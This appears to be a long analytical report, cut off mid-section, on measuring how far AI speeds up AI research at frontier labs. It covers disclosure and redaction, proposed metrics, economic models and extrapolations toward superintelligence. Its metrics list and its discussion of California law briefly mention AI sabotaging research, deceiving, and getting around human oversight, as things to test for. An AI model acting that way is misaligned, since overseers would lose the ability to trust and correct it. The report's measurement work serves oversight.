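In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these is a speedup multiplier, but repeated measurements could show whether AI is taking over more of the research.

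The company still decides what to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights that Anthropic's chief executive admitted this about the company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In the public version of its August risk report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The two versions are consistent, but someone who read only the public one would have been much more confident that the factor was below 2.

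Outside evaluators can see more. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. The evaluators could examine scores for internal models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, Anthropic's own estimates of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

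Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, without most of the evidence it found most informative. AP (2026) and other news outlets reported the conclusion, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

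Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators reached their conclusions separately, readers could at least see whether they agreed.

### Metrics for companies to track

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI's role in research and people's ability to oversee it. For each one, they judge how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the information would be:

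| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches planned sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
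| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
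| Division of computing power between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only the trials and staff surveys could measure researcher uplift directly, but other metrics would help to check an estimate. When Kwa calculated the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from their code output, he had to guess how much time they spent coding, which time-tracking software could measure. Figures on how a company uses its computing power would show whether it is running more AI for its own research or serving more customers. A rise in the share of spending that goes to computing power is more ambiguous, since AI could be replacing labour or the company could have paid for a larger training run.

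Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened. If AI did nearly all research tasks but progress still depended on people choosing the direction, automating that choice could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organisations check the results or collect the data by a standard method.

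### What the California and New York laws reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to internal use of AI models as well as public releases. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of this risk.

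The published framework describes how a company intends to handle the risk from internal models. The law does not require the company to publish a speedup multiplier, the date staff began using a model, or the amount of computing power it uses for automated research. A summary sent to the state might mention acceleration if the company considers it part of a catastrophic risk, but the public might not see that summary. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

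New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a company's researchers became twice as fast, that would not in itself be an incident the company had to report. Outsiders therefore could not rely on either law to learn how much AI speeds up research.

### The case for and against secrecy

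Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious because data on which training methods benefit most from AI, or on how a company divides its computing power, could save a rival months of experiments. If self-acceleration is dangerous, helping more companies achieve it could increase the danger.

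The objection is weaker for a single summary figure. Rivals could learn from a multiplier of 2 that AI is useful for research, which they already know, but not how to get the same benefit. It might still encourage them to invest more. The hardest case is evidence about bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted. Rivals could use it to decide what to work on, but the public needs it to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. A company also has commercial reasons to keep this evidence secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it redacted something for safety or for profit.

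Confidential reporting avoids some of this conflict. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems to receive the most sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. But because there are only a few leading companies, each might still be able to use a total to estimate what the others are doing. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful approach, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and other internal evidence.

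Companies could also have to release their models sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for AI legislation. Patel describes one of Amodei's ideas as a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days first. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. The two risks are not quite the same, however, because a company can choose who uses an internal model, while a public one has to be safe in the hands of millions of strangers, some of whom want help with a weapon.

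Patel's rule would remove the release lag and give outsiders about three months to measure a model's effect before the company could use it to build the next one. But he also suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals cannot use them to speed up their own during the waiting period. Outsiders could then test the model on ordinary software but not on advanced AI research, where its effect matters most.

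## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Doubling researchers' speed does not double the pace of AI progress, because experiments take time to run however fast people think, and part of the progress comes from training larger models.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts limit the overall gain. The same limit applies to any work in which only some steps get faster. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ g], where s is the share of time that the accelerated steps used to take and g is their speedup. Uplift on old tasks has the same formula.

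Suppose a round of research takes ten days. A researcher spends six of them designing the experiment, writing code and analysing the results, and the experiment runs for the other four.

| Speedup of the researcher's work | Length of one round | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 days | 1 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 days | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 days | 2.17 |
| Unlimited | 0 + 4 = 4 days | 2.5 |

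The law is exact only if every round needs the same steps in the same proportions, and researchers can often change them. With more time to think, they might design a shorter experiment or drop one that is unlikely to work. They can also start another project while they wait, but it will need chips too. The company's supply of computing power then sets the limit, unless extra thinking can make up for the experiments they can't run.

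### Labour and experiment compute as joint inputs

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes this trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas production function. Its inputs are labour and experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas:

speed of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. If researchers become twice as fast and experiment compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Kwa applies the formula to the uplift of 2.83 that he inferred from Anthropic's code output, and gets 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the speed of progress with the same compute would need an uplift of 2^(1 ÷ 0.55) = 3.53.

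The exponents are based on judgement rather than measurement, and Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. An uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 2.07 times as fast if the labour exponent is 0.7, and 1.37 times as fast if it is 0.3. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes an uplift of 2.7 in the first case and 10 in the second.

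*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a way to check one's view of how much labour matters. It describes a hypothetical AI company with the same computing power as today's leaders, but fewer researchers and much less time. Someone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with much faster researchers to make far more. With Greenblatt's exponents, researchers working at a tenth of normal speed would make 28% of normal progress. But the argument assumes that labour matters as much above today's level as below it. If companies already have just enough researchers to keep their chips busy, slowing those researchers down would reduce progress a lot, while speeding them up would add little.

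AI assistance also uses computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute that runs AI models as a separate input, which can run short independently of the compute for experiments. Suppose a company diverts a fifth of its experiment compute to run the agents that give its researchers their 2.83-fold uplift. Algorithmic progress is then 2.83^0.55 × 0.8^0.45 = 1.60 times as fast, instead of 1.77.

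Duplicated work could lower the figure further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a penalty for parallel research, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress. For example, if progress grew as effort to the power of 0.8, 1.77 would fall to 1.58. The penalty should be smaller for serial uplift than for parallel uplift.

Experiment compute also grows for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, so research effort can grow much more than AI assistance alone would explain. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 3^0.45 = 1.6 each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, research effort would be 5.1 times today's unassisted level, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two.

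### From algorithms to AI progress as a whole

Kwa treats 1.77 as the overall speedup, but Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithmic progress and leaves out growth in training compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so

overall speedup = ⅔ × speed of algorithmic progress + ⅓

An uplift of 2.83 then gives an overall speedup of 1.51. An overall speedup of 2 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3 instead of 3.52.

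It is uncertain how much AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from training compute. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's assessment that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. It stresses that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's method, making researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.23, and they would have to be 3.7 times as productive for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

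### Cotra's conversion

Cotra works in the opposite direction. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster the company's researchers must be if AI is the cause.

Her calculation assumes that training compute keeps growing at the same rate, so all the acceleration has to come from algorithms. She estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure fits Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms account for two-thirds of ordinary progress, and the higher figure fits an even split between algorithms and compute.

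Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives each an exponent of one half. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the uplift needed for a given speedup in algorithmic progress is the square of that speedup. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, she widens her range for the algorithmic speedup to between 2 and 3, and gets an uplift of roughly 4 to 9.

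Finally, she accounts for the remaining ideas being harder. In the past, hiring more researchers and adding computing power made up for this and kept progress steady. When progress accelerates, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce doesn't grow any faster. The uplift from AI then has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace.

Suppose that research effort (labour and experiment compute combined) must grow by 40% a year to keep algorithms improving steadily, and normally does. Algorithmic progress then runs at 2.5 times its old pace for six months. The company has made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress with only six months' growth in staff and computing power, so its growth in effort is nine months behind. To maintain the pace, it needs 1.4^0.75 = 1.29 times as much effort. If faster researchers have to provide all of this, their uplift must rise by a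 factor of 1.29² = 1.66, from 2.5² = 6.25 to about 10, which is also Cotra's rough estimate. After a full year at the faster pace, the uplift would have to be about 17.

### Why the answers differ

Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's 10 are different quantities, though both are researcher uplifts linked to a doubled pace of progress. Kwa's figure is the uplift that would double *algorithmic* progress *at the moment researchers speed up*. Cotra's is the uplift researchers must have now if *all* AI progress has been twice as fast *for several months*.

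Changing three assumptions in turn raises the figure from 3.5 to about 10. Including training compute as a third of progress raises it to 5.3. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.55 to 0.5 then raises it to 6.25, and accounting for six months of ideas getting harder to find, under the example's assumptions, brings it to about 10. Most of the gap therefore comes from training compute and harder ideas, and little from the disagreement about the exponents. Greenblatt explicitly sets diminishing returns aside, so his 5.3 does not contradict Cotra's 10.

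Other estimates are further apart. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model behind the successors to *AI 2027* requires an uplift of about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Its staff survey had a median of 4, which suggests a requirement of about 40. Greenblatt doubts this because, by his formula, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. For the requirement to be 40, the exponent on labour would have to be only about 0.25. He also raises the possibility that the survey mostly captured general impressions, in which case its figure of 4 was not a researcher uplift.

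Cotra infers researcher uplift from overall speedup, which also magnifies errors because it squares them. According to Mowshowitz, the uncertainty around METR's twofold figure runs from about 1.3 to 3. If training compute accounts for a third of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, those limits correspond to researcher uplifts of 2.1 and 16, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Inferring overall speedup from uplift shrinks errors, so a poor estimate of uplift can still give a fairly good estimate of overall speedup.

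Extra experiment compute could greatly reduce the uplift required. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 5.3, but an uplift of 2.5 would be enough if experiment compute also rose 2.5-fold above its usual trend. Tadepalli concludes that AI would then account for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, not the 80% that METR estimated.

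### Whether labour can replace experiments

All of these conversions use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If labour is a poor substitute, computing power limits progress however fast researchers become. For an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the fastest possible algorithmic progress is

maximum speed = (1 ÷ weight of compute)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

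With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for compute, AI progress can reach at most 6.4 times its old speed at an elasticity of 0.7, and 2.2 times at 0.5. The 0.5 case gives the same results as Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of zero, faster researchers do not help without more experiments.

The value of 0.7 comes from a 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI cites it in an argument that Forethought, a research organisation, discusses in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Forethought thinks that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than one input can replace another in other fields.

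In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose over this period while computation became much cheaper. If computing power and employees can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee.

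Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. This means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. The two therefore look like good substitutes.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. Computation became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of units of computation, they get an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding labour would not help without more experiments.

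The data are too weak to decide between these results. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The data also come from companies that could hire more people but not people who thought ten times as fast, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI that speeds up each researcher.

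The history of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces how much memory a language model needs, supports the concern about large experiments. Epoch AI explains that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value was not obvious. It later became important in large models. Researchers limited to small experiments could easily have dismissed it, however much time they had to think.

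The long-run record, however, is hard to reconcile with the idea that research needs people and computing power in fixed proportions. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the proportions were fixed, one of the two would have been almost worthless at the beginning or the end of this period. The record could still fit a need for a fixed number of near-frontier experiments per researcher, because models also grew enormously and that number may have changed much less.

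Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine a company with abundant AI workers who did everything 30 times as fast as people, and to say how much sooner one of their own past projects would have finished there. The researchers mentioned the computing power for large experiments and the time these take to run as bottlenecks, but they also expected gains from better-designed experiments.

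Some forecasters go further and leave labour out of their models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, partly because this simplifies the model. Under that assumption, researcher uplift would have no effect on AI progress, which conflicts with METR's conclusion that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the evidence.

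At the uplifts researchers have estimated from code, the elasticity makes only a moderate difference to the overall speedup unless it is close to zero. With a researcher uplift of 2.83, the overall speedup is 1.37 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.61 if it is 2.58. With an uplift of 10, the speedups are 1.65 and 3.72, so a bottleneck that is barely noticeable today could greatly limit progress later. The table compares the assumptions. Except in the top row, training compute accounts for a third of ordinary progress, and labour has a weight of 0.55 in the rows with a stated elasticity.

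| Assumption | Overall speedup at uplift 2 | At uplift 2.83 | At uplift 10 | Uplift needed for an overall speedup of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents, ignoring training compute (Kwa) | 1.46 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt's exponents, including training compute | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.70 | 5.3 |
| Equal exponents and six months of harder ideas (after Cotra) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.98 | About 10 |
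| Labour easily replaces compute (elasticity 2.58) | 1.34 | 1.61 | 3.72 | 4.1 |
| Labour partly replaces compute (elasticity 0.7) | 1.28 | 1.45 | 2.12 | 8.0 |
| Amdahl's law (elasticity 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.65 | Impossible |
| Labour cannot replace compute (elasticity 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |

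## Whether a single reading can show self-acceleration

If AI makes AI progress go twice as fast, it can seem obvious that progress is accelerating itself. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Without AI, the overall speedup is 1, by definition.
2. The overall speedup is now 2.
3. Therefore, AI has raised the pace of AI progress.

The argument is valid as long as 2 is the overall speedup and not researcher uplift. It also shows that some feedback has already taken place, because AI once gave researchers no help and has since become good enough to double the pace. But self-acceleration is a continuing loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research further. A measurement of today's speedup can't show that the loop is still running, because that depends on whether the next improvement will raise the speedup above 2.

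### A model of the feedback loop

The gap is easier to see in a simple growth model:

dC/dt = g × m(C)

C is the capability of the best AI systems, and dC/dt is how fast it grows. The pace without AI is g, and m(C) is the overall speedup from AI of capability C. If we measure capability in years of progress at the pre-AI pace, g starts at 1. When m is 2, each calendar year brings two years' worth of progress.

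Whether the pace is rising depends on the slope of m, which is how much the speedup increases for each unit of capability. If g is constant, then

acceleration = g² × m × slope of m

One reading gives m but not its slope. If the slope is zero, there is no acceleration, however large m is.

A reading of 2 today is compatible with three different futures. In one, AI has made coding almost instant but cannot help with anything else. Even better coding would then save researchers no more time, so m would stay at 2 and progress would continue at a steady pace, faster than without AI.

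Now suppose m rises by 1 with each further year's worth of progress. At a pace of 2, the next year's worth takes six months. The following year's worth takes four months at a pace of 3, and the one after that takes three months at a pace of 4.

The speedup can also rise while the observed pace stays flat. Suppose m rises in the same way, but ideas have become so much harder to find that g has fallen to ½ and keeps falling just fast enough to cancel the growth in m. AI now accounts for half of the pace, and its share must grow each year to keep the pace flat.

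| What happens to m | Pace today, compared with before AI | m after a year | Pace after a year | Progress during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 years' worth |
| Keeps rising | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 years' worth |
| Keeps rising, but ideas get harder | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 year's worth |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues for something close to the last row. He thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, because each further step takes exponentially more resources. By his calculation, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote in September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That report is hard to reconcile with a flat pace at that company.

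### Faster than without AI and faster than in the past

The flat-pace example shows that progress can be twice as fast as it would be without AI and still no faster than it used to be. The reverse is also possible. In terms of the model,

pace now ÷ pace then = (g now ÷ g then) × (m now ÷ m then)

A speedup multiplier measures m now, while a trend in benchmark scores measures the whole right-hand side, including any change in g.

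The writer Benjamin Todd faced this problem in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared to deliver about six months of progress in two. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations: the result could be a fluke, Anthropic could have done an unusually large training run, AI could be learning general skills that help it with much longer tasks, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd favoured the first two. An unusually large training run raises g only temporarily, because it brings forward progress that would have come later.

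He also checked whether the speedup was large enough to explain the jump. He thought AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Making six months of progress in two months requires a factor of 3. An estimate of m can therefore rule out AI assistance as the main cause of an acceleration, even though it cannot show what the next model will add.

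An earlier acceleration also had a plausible cause other than AI assistance, which was the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). *METR Time Horizons* noted that AI time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. But in November 2026 horizons were still growing tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Other causes may have replaced the expansion of reinforcement learning, or that expansion may have lasted longer than expected.

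METR's assessment of Anthropic contains both comparisons. The doubled pace is relative to the past. METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is relative to what would have happened without AI. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use for m. Outsiders can check the attribution less easily than the trend because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

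### Estimating the slope from two generations of AI

A single experiment can provide information about the slope if it compares an older model with a newer one. In METR's fixed-task pilot, for instance, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make algorithmic progress 1.8^0.55 = 1.38 times as fast, however much Opus 4.6 already helped.

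The effect on overall progress does depend on how much the older model helped, because training compute contributes a fixed part of the total:

| Researcher uplift from Opus 4.6 | Researcher uplift from Fable 5 | m with Opus 4.6 | m with Fable 5 | Increase in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.55 | 2.02 | 0.47 |

A third group working without AI would show which row is right. The analyst then calculates the slope by dividing the increase in m by the difference in capability between the models, as measured, for example, on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

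This calculation assumes that the task is typical of AI research, that participants are equally good at using both models, and that the formula for converting researcher uplift into overall progress holds. Even then, the experiment gives only the slope between two existing models, and the next model could add less. It also does not measure g, so it cannot show whether ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to cancel the gain.

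Surveys can also compare model generations. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. With Greenblatt's exponents, the 30% figure implies a researcher uplift of (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = 1.34.

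Tadepalli contrasts this with an uplift of 7, which he had used earlier to explain Anthropic's acceleration. He calculates that if researchers were seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI, but he doubts that its staff would agree.

The two uplifts have different baselines, though. The 7 is measured against working without AI, while OpenAI's researchers compared one model with another, so their total uplift is 1.34 times whatever GPT-5.2 already provided. For that total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make them more than five times as fast. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of only 2 from Opus 4.6. The survey is still evidence against a sevenfold uplift at OpenAI, but weaker evidence than the gap between 1.3 and 7 suggests.

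### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's argument of November 2026 starts from METR's finding and adds an assumption about the slope. She observes that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace to nearly doubling it. If the effect keeps growing smoothly, another year's worth should double the pace again. At the new pace, that would take six months. The following doubling would take three months, and the one after it six weeks:

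6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra as writing that this "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Formally, the sum gives infinite capability after 12 months. Cotra expects progress to hit a limit on software efficiency, but thinks that limit is very far away. Her calculation holds the pace constant during each doubling. If the pace rose continuously, the same assumption would give infinite capability after about nine months.

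The result depends on how much progress it took to double the pace. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought counts about two years' worth over the same period. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress, the successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of two years.

The shape of m matters even more. Cotra assumes that each year's worth of progress multiplies m by 2, but the same history, from about 1 to 2, would also fit an increase of 1 with each year's worth:

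| How m grows | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 | Infinite capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each year's worth of progress | 6 months | 3 months | After 12 months |
| Doubles with every two years' worth | 12 months | 6 months | After 24 months |
| Rises by 1 with each year's worth | 10 months | 9 months | Never |

Even the bottom row is self-acceleration, and reaching eight times the old pace in just over a year and a half would be extraordinary. But we cannot tell from the history so far which row we are in. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically. He takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

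### Whether the pace will keep doubling

One reply to Cotra is that the recent doubling was a single step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, compares the trends of individual companies. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's trend looks about linear before and after its speedup. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because agents were not good enough then, so Anthropic's may be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving later. In that case g doubled but m did not, so there is nothing to compound.

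This could explain the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation. Lorica reports that METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, but that AI explains most of the faster pace today. A mixture is also possible. dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

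Tadepalli offers another explanation, faster growth in experiment compute, which METR did not rule out. He calculates that if experiment compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if researcher uplift did not change. An acceleration that depends on extra chips can continue only as long as the company keeps adding them faster than before. He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, the company that benefits most from it should be pulling ahead of the others.

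Davidson accepts that AI caused much of the acceleration and asks what this implies for each part of the feedback loop. The loop requires better AI to provide more research labour, that labour to increase total research effort despite limited computing power, and that effort to produce better AI. He concludes that the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had thought. The doubled pace also counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but it does not test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. He only slightly changes his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and thinks the question of continued acceleration "could still go either way".

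These parts of the loop need separate measurements. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use separate parameters for the initial speedup from automated research, the returns to further research, the duplication of work among parallel researchers, and the distance to the limits of software. A speedup multiplier helps estimate only the initial speedup. The returns have to be estimated from historical data. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* finds that the returns probably favour acceleration, the opposite of Naam's conclusion.

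There is also reason to expect m to keep rising. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels. Companies mostly want to know whether a change improves training, and AI can search persistently for such changes and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. It could be very useful without asking profound new questions. If Patel is right, m can rise a long way before it is limited by the research tasks AI does badly.

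### What a second reading adds

Forecasts by Lifland and colleagues show that a second reading can change the conclusion drawn from the first. From their existing model of AI progress, they kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for AI that could replace a company's entire research staff was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model forecast slower progress, because the two figures together implied slower growth in the speedup than the model typically produced from the November figure alone.

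A simpler extrapolation, based on how much the speedup increases with each point on the capabilities index, also depends on assumptions about the past. With the same current speedup, it gives July 2027 if AI did not speed up research at all a year earlier. The date moves to December 2027 if staff's own reports of past uplift are accurate, because some of the increase would then have come earlier.

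A steady pace could still bring very capable AI soon. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and still get AI that can replace the research staff by the end of 2027. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-time jump. Tadepalli objects that evidence about AI research does not show how quickly such systems would master other fields, since they might need data from those fields that takes time to collect. That objection applies whether or not progress is accelerating.

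The evidence required therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Is progress faster than it would be without AI? | One reading of the overall speedup |
| Is progress faster than in the past? | The pace of progress in two periods |
| Did the latest generation of AI increase the speedup? | Two readings, or one experiment that compares two generations |
| Does each generation add more to the speedup than the last? | Readings for three generations |
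| Is the loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress? | A trend in both the speedup and the pace, with evidence on computing power and how much harder ideas are getting |

Cotra's extrapolation implies an overall speedup of at least 4 by May 2027, six months after she wrote. The speedup will be about 3 if m rises by 1 with each year's worth of progress, and still about 2 if the doubling was a single step. Evaluators would also have to measure the pace of progress at the same time, because a speedup of 3 would mean something very different if the pace had not changed.

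## Small samples, missed signals and false alarms

A company could use its productivity trials as an alarm that goes off whenever the measured researcher uplift reaches 2. A false alarm is a reading above this threshold when the true uplift is below it, and a missed signal is the reverse. The risk of each depends on how precise the trial is, how often the company repeats it and whether the method is biased.

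### The precision of METR's trials

The typical error that chance alone produces in an estimate is called its standard error. METR did not state it for its trials of software developers, but it follows from the published 95% confidence intervals. Speedups multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms:

standard error = [ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)] ÷ (2 × 1.96)

The early-2025 trial estimated that tasks took between 1.02 and 1.39 times as long with AI (95% confidence interval). The natural logs of those limits are 0.020 and 0.329, so the standard error is (0.329 − 0.020) ÷ 3.92 = 0.079, which means the estimate would typically be off by about 8%.

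The standard error determines a trial's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial has at least 80% power at the usual 5% error rate if the true effect is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. The table shows the smallest speedup that meets this standard for each trial. The last column shows how often each trial would confuse a true speedup of 1.5 with one of 2, if the alarm threshold is a measured speedup of 1.73, halfway between them on a log scale.

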